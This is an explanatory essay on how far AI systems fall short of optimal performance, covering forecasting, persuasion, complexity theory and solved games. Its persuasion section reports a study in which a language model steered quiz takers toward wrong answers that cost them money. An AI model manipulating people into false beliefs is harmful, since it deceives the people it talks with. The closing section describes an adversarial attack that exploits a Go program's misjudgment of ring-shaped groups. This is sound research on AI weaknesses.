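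Forecasts of AI progress seem to contain such an error. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. He gives the example that in the summer of 2026, they put only a 5% chance on AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. One such forecast proves little, since events with a 5% probability do happen. But if forecasts are too low year after year, chance is an unlikely explanation, and forecasters could do better by raising them. Some experts deny that the error is systematic. If it is, humans and AI systems can be equally accurate and both be well below the best possible accuracy.

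AI forecasters also have weaknesses that developers can probably fix. De Neufville reports that they can't open some web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident. He infers that they are not close to their ceiling. Their main advantage is the amount of evidence they can examine. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and de Neufville says that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. The top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so a tie between people and bots may partly reflect the people's use of AI.

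There may be more room to improve on professionals in tasks where they compete less directly on accuracy. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared the startup Samaya's predictions of company earnings with Wall Street analysts' estimates, and Samaya's were better in 40 cases out of 50. If each comparison had been an independent coin toss, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 1 in 84,000. But companies tend to report earnings slightly above analysts' estimates. Because this error is predictable, a forecaster could win many of these comparisons just by adding a little to each estimate, which wouldn't take much intelligence.

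The evidence on short-term forecasting therefore favors a ceiling above both humans and current AI systems, by an unknown and possibly small margin. These contests leave out forecasts for many years ahead, where chaos should leave the least room for improvement. They also contain few conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. A system needs to answer conditional questions to choose among plans, so matching humans at predicting events doesn't establish that it matches them at choosing what to do.

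### Persuasion

Heninger and Johnson give a reason to expect a low ceiling on persuasion as well. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some aspects of human behavior impossible to predict, and a manipulator who can't predict how someone will respond has less control over them. This mostly limits precise, long-term control. In a conversation, a persuader can watch each response and adjust, so they can succeed without predicting what the other person will say.

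In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who earned a bonus for success. Participants took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while a persuader in a live chat tried to steer them toward either a right or a wrong answer. The model succeeded more often than the humans in both cases, and participants it steered toward wrong answers earned less money as a result.

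This result counts against the idea that ordinary people are already near the limit of persuasion, since a model from 2024 outdid them. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction concerns trained humans. The quiz takers acted against their own interests, but only because they believed a false answer to a question with a small prize. Persuading someone to give up their savings or break a safety rule is much harder. A fair test would compare AI systems with professional negotiators or fraudsters when the target has something serious to lose.

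## What computational complexity puts out of reach

An agent with all the evidence it needs may still run out of time before it works out the best action. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require, and people often cite its results as proof that no AI system can be optimal. Several of these results concern things an agent has to do, such as updating beliefs and planning. But most depend on unproved assumptions, and AI systems refuted one of the best-known assumptions in October 2026.

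### Polynomial and exponential time

The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT. You have n yes-or-no decisions to make and a list of conditions, each giving three ways to satisfy it. A café owner's list might include "hire Ann, or hire Bob, or close on Sundays". The problem is to determine whether some set of decisions satisfies every condition.

Checking one set of n yes-or-no decisions is quick, but there are 2^n possible sets. With 30 decisions, there are about a billion. With 100, a computer that checked a billion sets per second could need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

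Exhaustive search therefore takes exponential time. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. Some running times fall between the two, such as 2^√n, which is called subexponential. Suppose a computer can just manage a problem of size 10,000, and you replace it with one a thousand times faster:

| Running time | Largest problem before | Largest problem after |
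|---|---|---|
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 2^√n | 10,000 | about 12,100 |
| 2^n | 10,000 | about 10,010 |

A computer that is a thousand times faster can run about 2^10 times as many steps in the same time, which adds 10 to the exponent. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, the largest n the computer can handle rises by 10. If it takes 2^√n steps, √n rises from 100 to 110, so n rises from 10,000 to 12,100.

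A better algorithm can help more than a faster computer. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that solves 3-SAT problems with n decisions in about 1.618^n steps. In the time exhaustive search takes to handle 100 decisions, this method can handle about 144, and the best methods today, which take about 1.307^n steps, can handle about 259. All of these methods still take exponential time, so a computer a thousand times faster would let even the best of them handle only about 26 more decisions.

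P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard and belongs to NP, which makes it NP-complete. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

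These classes describe the worst case. An algorithm counts as exponential even if it is slow on only one input in a billion, as long as such inputs keep appearing as n grows.

### Inference, planning and chess

An agent that updates its beliefs has to calculate probabilities from evidence, such as the probability of each disease given a patient's symptoms. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that doing this exactly is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. You can see why by turning a 3-SAT problem into a question about probability. Toss a fair coin for each decision. The probability that the results satisfy every condition is

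number of solutions / 2^n

This probability is above zero if and only if a solution exists. A program that could always calculate such probabilities exactly in polynomial time could therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

Planning takes fairly little computation when an agent can see everything relevant about its situation. With 100 possible situations, 10 actions and 50 steps, a program can work backward from the last step. At each step, it considers up to 100 next situations for each action in each situation, so the total is about 100 × 10 × 50 × 100 = 5 million operations.

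If the agent sees only part of its situation, the best action can depend on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations at each step, there are about 10^15 different histories after 50 steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under partial observation for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable this way, includes NP, because a program can try one candidate solution after another and reuse the same memory. With no limit on the number of steps, some planning questions are uncomputable, as AIXI is.

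Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an n × n board requires exponential time. The result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, because they showed that chess on large boards is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, and some of those problems have been proved to need exponential time.

| Task | Hardness | Assumption needed to rule out polynomial time |
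|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilistic inference | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Planning under partial observation, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Perfect play in n × n chess | Exponential time | None |

P ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because it follows from P ≠ NP and could be true even if P = NP.

Even the chess result depends on details of the rules, because it requires positions where a win can take exponentially many moves. In tournaments, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If this rule also applied on large boards, games would be short enough for a program to search with polynomial memory, and nobody has proved that perfect play would then need exponential time. The theorem also doesn't apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 board, which has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the best move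 in each.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, but not one that takes about 2^√n steps on a formula with n variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis: for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers then used it to derive hardness results for hundreds of other problems.

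Both OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. For n decisions and m conditions, it is

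(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O stands for a constant factor that the formula leaves out. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c above zero the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps. But "eventually" is very far away. If the missing constant in the exponent were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would equal n at 65,536 decisions, the same as for exhaustive search. It would fall to half of n only at 2^256 decisions, a number with 78 digits.

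The actual constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2^131071 decisions and conditions. No computer could store a problem that large. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated the problem size at which Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best earlier methods. Majdoddin's improvements lowered it from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) decisions to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with about 2.6 billion digits. Majdoddin also proved that, in a simplified model of the computation required, no algorithm with the same grid-based structure gives any speedup below about 2^6000 decisions, so a practical version would need a different idea.

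The new algorithms also don't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that they don't help with the traveling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. That still takes about 2^n steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates far more than n yes-or-no decisions. Strassle (2026) proved a more general speed-up in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. If a program can guess a solution and check it in t steps, the problem can be solved in slightly less than 2^t steps. But for the traveling salesman problem, t is at least about n log n, since writing down a route takes that many steps, so this method is slower than the existing 2^n one.

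Many of the hardness results that used the hypothesis need only small changes. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new running time is consistent with this claim, but a running time of 2^√n would refute it.

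Other problems do have algorithms that take about 2^√n steps. One is deciding whether a map whose roads never cross has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The old hypothesis implied that no algorithm could be substantially faster. The 1990 hypothesis rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.49) steps. At n = 10,000, such an algorithm would lower the exponent only from 100 to about 91.

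The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis made no planning or inference problem easier in practice, but it weakened one common reason for believing that problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier that gives reasons to believe P ≠ NP. One is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and similar problems without success. The same reason had supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow warned that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the hypothesis's "strong" version, though he thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. Both the strong version and the original were refuted ten years later.

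P ≠ NP has more support than that. A more convincing argument, according to the draft, is that a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would also solve every other problem in NP, which seems too good to be true. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October brought P versus NP closer to a solution. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written on the same blog after the refutation, he still expected the problem to need techniques that AI won't find on its own. He also admitted that AI had surprised him before. In 2022 he had thought it was far from filling in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself.

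### Matrix multiplication, where the best exponent is known

Hardness results usually show that a task needs a lot of computation, but not how close the best known method is to the most efficient possible one. Matrix multiplication, which computers use in graphics, simulation and neural networks, is now an exception. Two n × n tables of numbers have n² entries each, and the method taught in school multiplies them in about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and later work had reduced it to about n^2.371 by 2024.

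No method for multiplying two n×n matrices can have an exponent below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected 2 to be achievable. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," but admitted that scientific and wishful thinking were hard to tell apart on this question.

The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with this exponent, and several mathematicians then proved the result in other ways. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. To do this, OpenAI assumed that a better method exists and used it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate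 theorem allows.

OpenAI also proved a limit for matrices of any particular size. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, no matter how many additions are used. For n = 10,000, the school method uses 10^12 multiplications and the limit is 5 × 10^8, so no intelligence could reduce the number of multiplications by a factor of more than 2,000. The best possible method at this size may need many more operations than the limit, because the theorem is exact only about the exponent. Maier expects no effect on practical computing.

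A system that finds a method with an exponent of 9/4 has therefore reached the optimum by this one measure, even though the proof that no better exponent exists came later. Expert opinion about an optimum can also be wrong in either direction, since many researchers were too pessimistic about 3-SAT and too optimistic about matrix multiplication.

### Whether hardness implies errors that matter

If P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time program for 3-SAT must fail on infinitely many inputs. Nothing follows about how often it will fail in practice, because hard inputs may be rare. Suppose someone draws 6,000 conditions at random for 1,000 decisions. A random set of decisions satisfies each condition with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is

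2^1000 × (7/8)^6000 ≈ 10^−47

A random 3-SAT problem asks whether a set of yes-or-no decisions can satisfy a list of randomly chosen conditions, each involving three of the decisions. These problems are hardest at about 4.27 conditions per decision. With far fewer conditions, almost all of them have a solution, and with far more, almost none do, so a program can almost always answer correctly without checking the individual conditions.

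Many real problems have structure that a program can use. When a modern 3-SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which of its earlier choices caused it and adds a condition to avoid repeating them. Such solvers often solve very large problems quickly, though they can still take exponential time on some. Fortnow predicts that no version of the new subexponential algorithm will ever beat them in practice. He also writes that we are running out of real-world problems that we would need P = NP to tackle.

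He names codebreaking as the exception. Code designers choose problems that are hard in almost every case, so the difference between worst and typical cases doesn't help an attacker much. The same could happen wherever an opponent chooses the problem.

An agent may also not need an exact answer. In the coin-toss example, the hard part was distinguishing a probability of zero from a probability that might be as small as 1 in 2^100. A program that simulates the coins 10,000 times can estimate the probability to within about one percentage point, which is enough for most decisions.

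But approximation can be hard too. Suppose a doctor wants the probability of a disease given 30 test results, and a simulated patient matches each result half the time. Only about one simulated patient in a billion will match all 30, so a simple simulation has to discard almost every patient it generates. Better methods avoid much of this waste in many Bayesian networks, but not in all. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that computing even a rough estimate of such a probability is NP-hard in the worst case.

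Complexity theory can sometimes show how good an approximation can be. A city wants every street to have a camera at one end or the other, using as few cameras as possible. A simple rule is to pick any street without a camera, put one at each end, and repeat until every street is covered. No two streets picked this way share a junction, so each needs its own camera, and the rule uses at most twice the minimum. Fortnow lists a proof of the unique games conjecture among the results in OpenAI's October release. Together with earlier work by Subhash Khot and Oded Regev, the proof implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably better than twice the minimum in every city unless P = NP.

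In this problem, a superhuman system working in polynomial time can't guarantee much better results than a rule anyone can follow. It could still find much better solutions for real cities. For example, it might know a city well enough to use only 5% more cameras than necessary. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only limits the worst case.

People face the same limits. A brain is a physical system with a limited number of steps available, and nobody has shown that it can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Suppose that finding the best plan for n decisions takes 2^n steps, and that a human team with its computers can do it for up to 40 decisions. A system with a billion times as much computing power can do it for up to about 70, so it can always find the best plan for 41 to 70 decisions, while the team can't. Neither can be sure of finding the best plan for 1,000 decisions,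 but the system may find a much better imperfect one.

Computational hardness therefore keeps a system from reaching the optimum, but the system can still be far better than people. If anything, hard problems leave more room for such a lead than easy ones such as tic-tac-toe.

Computational hardness also doesn't make a system's errors easier for people to see. If you have a shorter delivery route than the system's, you can prove that its route is too long by adding up the distances. But to find the shorter route, you have to search the same enormous set of possibilities as the system did, usually with less computing power. You will succeed only if you notice something the system overlooked, and complexity theory gives no estimate of how often that happens.

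## Superhuman game programs measured against perfect play

In a few games, we can count a program's errors directly. In a solved position, we know the best result the player to move can force, so we can check whether the program's move preserves that result.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) points out that Elo ratings, which rate players by their results against one another, measure only relative strength. Matches can still prove that programs make errors. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues) notes that when the best programs play against themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others. Perfect play from the same starting position would always give the same result, so some of these games must contain errors, but the results don't show how many.

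### How an exact solver labels a move

Many exact solvers use retrograde analysis, which the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as working backward from the end of the game. Give a position the value 1 if the player to move can force a win, 0 if the best result is a draw and −1 if the player must lose against best play. Finished positions have known values, and every other value follows from

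value of a position = the highest −(value of the next position), over all legal moves

The minus sign is there because a good position for your opponent is a bad one for you. Suppose your three legal moves leave your opponent in positions worth 1, 0 and −1. The third move wins, so your position is worth 1 and the other two moves are errors. Boige and colleagues measure the size of an error as the value of the position minus the value that the chosen move secures, so the first move is an error of size 2 and the second an error of size 1.

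Studies differ in what they count as an error. The chess studies below count only moves that change the result, so a slow win is as good as a fast one. The awari study counts every lost stone, and the Connect Four study also counts moves that delay a win or hasten a loss. A difference in error rates between games, such as 1% in one and 20% in another, may therefore come more from the definitions than from the programs.

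### Awari

Awari is an African board game in which two players move 48 stones around twelve pits, and a player who captures more than 24 wins. *Awari Is Solved* (Romein and Bal, 2002) reports the value of all 889 billion positions, which took 144 processors 51 hours to calculate. Perfect play leads to a draw.

Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion level, met at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Checked against perfect play over eight of their games, Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, though people had expected nearly optimal play. Some errors came as early as the third move, while the programs were still following their stored openings. Marvin won the deciding game despite making 13 wrong moves.

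The programs were wrong on about one move in six, but most of these errors were small, and the average loss was about a quarter of a stone per move. Romein and Bal estimated that the programs would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21, which is about three stones short of the 24 each side gets with perfect play.

Human experts were not reliable judges of these errors. The published commentary on the last game criticized one of Marvin's moves and recommended another. According to the database, Marvin's move was correct and the recommended one loses a stone.

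### Chess endgames

Tablebases list the result of perfect play for all chess endgames with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Such programs combine a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations.

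The researchers tested an early version of the network and a strong one, each with and without a small search of 400 simulations. They used every position with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the result, leaving out trivial endgames. On the 20.6 million four-piece positions, the combined error rates were:

| Network | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
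| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 errors, or about one in 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. More search usually reduced errors further. In one position, two king moves win and a third draws, and the program chose the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

The strong network had a higher error rate in unusual positions. Only about 3% of the tested positions with a queen against a rook were draws. Without search, the network erred in 2% of those draws but only 0.15% of the wins.

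*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, extended the comparison to Stockfish, the leading chess engine, and to some five-piece endgames. Without search, Stockfish's network erred in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela's network erred in 1.32% and 1.07%, respectively. Searching 400 positions sharply reduced both programs' errors in the four endgames where the researchers tried it.

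With a queen and a rook against a lone pawn, Stockfish's raw network gave away the win in only 0.26% of winning positions. But in 87% of those failures, the pawn was under attack, and Sadmine and colleagues say human players usually don't miss the capture.

These rates probably overstate how often the engines err in normal use. Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to an Elo rating of 2850, the highest setting Stockfish offered, although its full strength is much greater. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), which used the same version of Stockfish, notes that the engine picks some moves at random when its strength is limited. Some of the measured errors may therefore come from this handicap. Both engines also normally search far more than 400 positions.

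An engine can also look up the best move in positions that have already been solved. According to *Learning to Play*, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used a database of five-piece endings, and the checkers program Chinook got much of its strength from a database of eight-piece endings. Where an exact solver exists, developers can remove a program's errors by attaching the solver. In practice, the remaining errors are in unsolved positions, where they can't be counted.

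### Go endgames

A Go board fills up during play, so researchers can't build tablebases for positions with few pieces left. But late in some games, the board splits into regions that don't affect one another. A solver can then analyze each region separately and combine the results.

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The hardest test was a set of 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White can win each by half a point, but often only one or two first moves work. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58% of the problems without search and 74% with a search of 100 visits (positions examined).

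The researchers also had the solver play out slightly modified versions of nine of the problems, which produced 126 mostly easier positions. KataGo chose correctly in 98.3% of these. In matches against the solver that started from such positions, with KataGo on the winning side, it kept the win 90.8% of the time (109 out of 120, according to Haque, Husna and colleagues). Even a low error rate per move can add up over a game. At 98.3% accuracy per move, KataGo would get six difficult moves in a row right about 90% of the time.

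More search didn't reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily, to about 60% on the hard problems, but the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after a short search and replaced it with a losing one after a longer search. In another, it never found the only winning move, even with 200,000 visits, and estimated White's chance of winning at about one in three when White could force a win.

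With only 22 problems in a set, changing two answers moves the success rate by 9 points, so part of the decline may be chance. Husna and Müller suspect that KataGo was partly guessing in these positions. Its network seems to rely on a heuristic, since it often prefers a simple capture to a slightly more valuable move elsewhere. Such a small loss would rarely matter in an ordinary game, but in these problems it makes the answer wrong.

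### Connect Four and Chomp

KataGo and Leela learned mainly by playing against themselves. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style agents on two games with exact solvers to test whether self-play leads to perfect play.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. The player who starts can force a win by opening in the center. The agent played 60 games against itself and matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves, or 78.5%. Every game contained an error, and the first came within the first two moves on average. The agent matched the solver in 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves, or 59%.

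A game lasted about 36 moves. If each move has a 78.5% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect game is

0.785^36 ≈ 0.0002

Even an agent that was right 98% of the time would play only about half of its games perfectly, so the absence of perfect games adds little evidence beyond the 78.5% figure.

The figure is also lower because the strict definition of an error includes moves that only make a win slower or a loss faster. Kong and colleagues print one game in full, and 3 of its 8 errors in 39 moves were of this kind. The other five changed the result under perfect play, starting with an opening move that turned a forced win into a forced loss. The player who made that move still won because the opponent also made errors.

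Chomp is played on a grid of squares. Each move removes a square together with everything below it and to its right, and the player who has to take the top left corner loses. The starting player has a simple winning method on a square board: remove everything except the top row and left column, then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In the games Kong and colleagues show, the agent played correctly on square boards but badly on 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards, where this method doesn't work.

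The researchers then trained new agents in the same way but with an extra reward for agreeing with the solver. These agents could not consult the solver during play.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Perfect games out of 60 | Random positions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% | 0 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver labels | 84.9% | 0 | 43 of 56 |
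| Chomp, 9 × 10 | Self-play only | 60.9% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | With solver labels | 94.8% | 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | Self-play only | 47.4% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | With solver labels | 100% | 60 | 29 of 35 |

The agent that played 60 perfect games on the 10 × 11 board still erred in 6 of 35 random positions. It had learned the positions that come up when it plays against a copy of itself, and a different opponent might lead it into others. Perfect play requires a correct choice in every position, so even this agent doesn't meet that standard.

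The new agents had the same kind of network and search as the old ones, so a lack of computing power did not cause the poor results in Chomp. Kong and colleagues suspect that the training signal did. An AlphaZero-style network learns how good a position is from who went on to win. In the Connect Four games, players in lost positions went on to win 14% of the time because their opponents made mistakes, and training on such games teaches the network to rate lost positions as good.

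Boige and colleagues found more evidence that the errors came from training. They compared AlphaZero with a simpler method that learns a position's value from the estimated values of the positions one move later. The simpler method needed much less computation and estimated values more accurately. When they used its estimates in AlphaZero's search, AlphaZero made fewer errors against the solvers for Connect Four and the connection game Hex, whatever the size of the search. Like the flawed sorting networks, these agents were not bounded-optimal, because they kept errors that could have been avoided on the same hardware.

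None of this shows how often a superhuman program errs. Kong and colleagues report no matches against people, and they trained each Connect Four agent on about 14,000 games, while the famous programs learned from millions. A person who knows the right opening in Connect Four plays the first move better than their agent did. The course presentation *AlphaZero* describes another small replication that scored 50% against a perfect solver. If each side starts half the games, that is the highest possible score, since a perfect solver wins every Connect Four game it starts. This score treats slow and fast wins alike, but it suggests that self-play can get much closer to perfection than the 78.5% implies.

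### Chess engines at full strength

No solver can check a whole game of chess, but matches between engines give a minimum number of errors. In many engine tests, two programs play each opening twice, swapping colors. If the opening is a draw with perfect play, a perfect engine gets at least half a point from each game. If White can force a win, the engine gets a full point as White. Either way, it scores at least one point out of two against any opponent. An engine that scores less than one point from the pair must therefore have made an error that changed a result.

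The Stockfish team reports that version 19, released in 2026, gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it. Version 19 wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. In Stockfish's own tests, version 18 had gained up to 46 points over version 17. The older versions were therefore not perfect, and neither is version 19, because it still loses some game pairs to version 18.

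Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports on the 100-game final of the 2026 Top Chess Engine Championship. The score was 59–41, according to a forum user whom Blass (2026) quotes in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*. An engine can gain at most two points on its opponent in each pair of games, so the 18-point margin means that Reckless lost at least 9 of the 50 pairs. If each side makes about 60 moves per game, Reckless made at least one result-changing error per 670 moves, and the true rate could be much higher.

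The gap between the finalists is not closing either. Blass lists the losers' scores in the six previous finals, which range from 41.5 to 48. If both engines were approaching perfect play, the score should approach 50–50.

But the organizers choose risky, unbalanced openings, which make errors more likely to affect the result. They do this because games between top engines are otherwise rarely decisive, according to The Spectator. Decisive games are also rare in correspondence chess, in which players can use engines and think for days about a move. In one recent world championship, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. If chess is a draw, as most experts believe, full-strength engines may almost never make a losing error from the normal starting position.

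A drawn game can also look faultless because one engine missed a win and the other never detected the danger. Top engines do misjudge positions. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes a game in which Stockfish for a while evaluated an ending as winning when Leela could hold it. In another, Stockfish evaluated a position as winning and Leela evaluated it as roughly equal, though the summary calls such large disagreements rare. Agreement between these two engines is weaker evidence of a correct evaluation than it seems, because the Stockfish team uses a Leela network to score Stockfish's training positions, so the engines may share some errors.

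*truth from zero* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, describes a different way to estimate how far programs are from perfect play. Players with higher ratings make smaller errors on average, and the relationship is very close to a straight line. Extending the line to an average error of zero gives an estimated rating for perfect play. But in unsolved positions the errors have to be measured with another engine, so the estimate leaves out any error that engine would make too. The post also proposes testing AlphaZero on endgames with known answers, as Haque, Wei and Müller later did with Leela.

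The direct evidence is therefore strong only for the end of the game, where even a small search reduces errors to one in tens of thousands of positions. For the rest of the game, matches prove that the best engines still make errors in difficult positions, but they don't show how many.

### What an error costs

Suppose a program makes one result-changing error in 50 moves, and a game lasts 40 moves. A perfect opponent punishes every error, so the program fails to get the result it should in

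1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55% of games

To benefit from an error, a human opponent has to notice it and then play well enough to keep the advantage. If that happens after one error in 1,000, the human benefits in about one game in 1,250, so perfect play would improve the program's results against people by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This program is almost optimal when measured by results against humans, although it would do badly against a solver.

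A move that a solver labels an error can be the best choice against a person. Suppose a position is drawn, and a safe move guarantees the draw, worth half a point. A risky move loses to one difficult reply, but this opponent finds that reply only 10% of the time and otherwise loses. The risky move is worth 0.9 points on average. A solver would label it an error because it doesn't guarantee the draw against every opponent, but an optimal agent that knew these odds would choose it. A solver's error rate can therefore overstate how far a program is from an optimal agent.

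The same rate can also understate the danger, because an opponent who knows which positions a program misplays can steer the game toward them, as people have done to KataGo with adversarial attacks.

An error rate also doesn't show whether people can find the errors. The awari commentators tried to correct a program that was right. But in the Go problems, people did better than KataGo. Berlekamp and Wolfe worked out the solutions with a mathematical theory of endgames, without a solver, and KataGo's search still misses some of the winning moves. These positions are rare and were designed to be difficult, so they are weak evidence of how KataGo usually plays. They still show that a program can be superhuman at a game without being efficient relative to people who have the right theory.

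## Errors that people can still find in superhuman systems

KataGo's mistakes in the endgame problems rarely lose it a game, because those positions almost never come up in real play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a weakness that an opponent can exploit in nearly every game.

### An attack on KataGo

The researchers trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but couldn't read its weights, so anyone with a working copy of KataGo could do the same.

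The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing when doing so could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played next.

Training against the repaired program produced a second adversary with a different method. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

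| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search clearly helps, but 50 games are too few to show whether the last tenfold increase helped.

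Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which defeats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges rings. To find where the misjudgment arises, the researchers compared the network's activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, so that the ring is closed in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar up to the network's 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Search fails to correct the error, probably because the network also guides the search. If the network rates the ring as almost certainly safe, the program spends little time on moves that threaten it.

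Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. A human professional with that handicap would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to people in Go as a whole. Someone who knows about the rings can predict that its 99% estimate is far too high, and can name a better strategy, which is to play KataGo's moves but rescue a threatened ring in time. The gain depends on the opponents. If one in 10,000 uses the attack and wins 97% of the time, handling rings correctly would raise KataGo's overall win rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Against an opponent who always uses the attack, it would turn most losses into wins.

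### Three defenses

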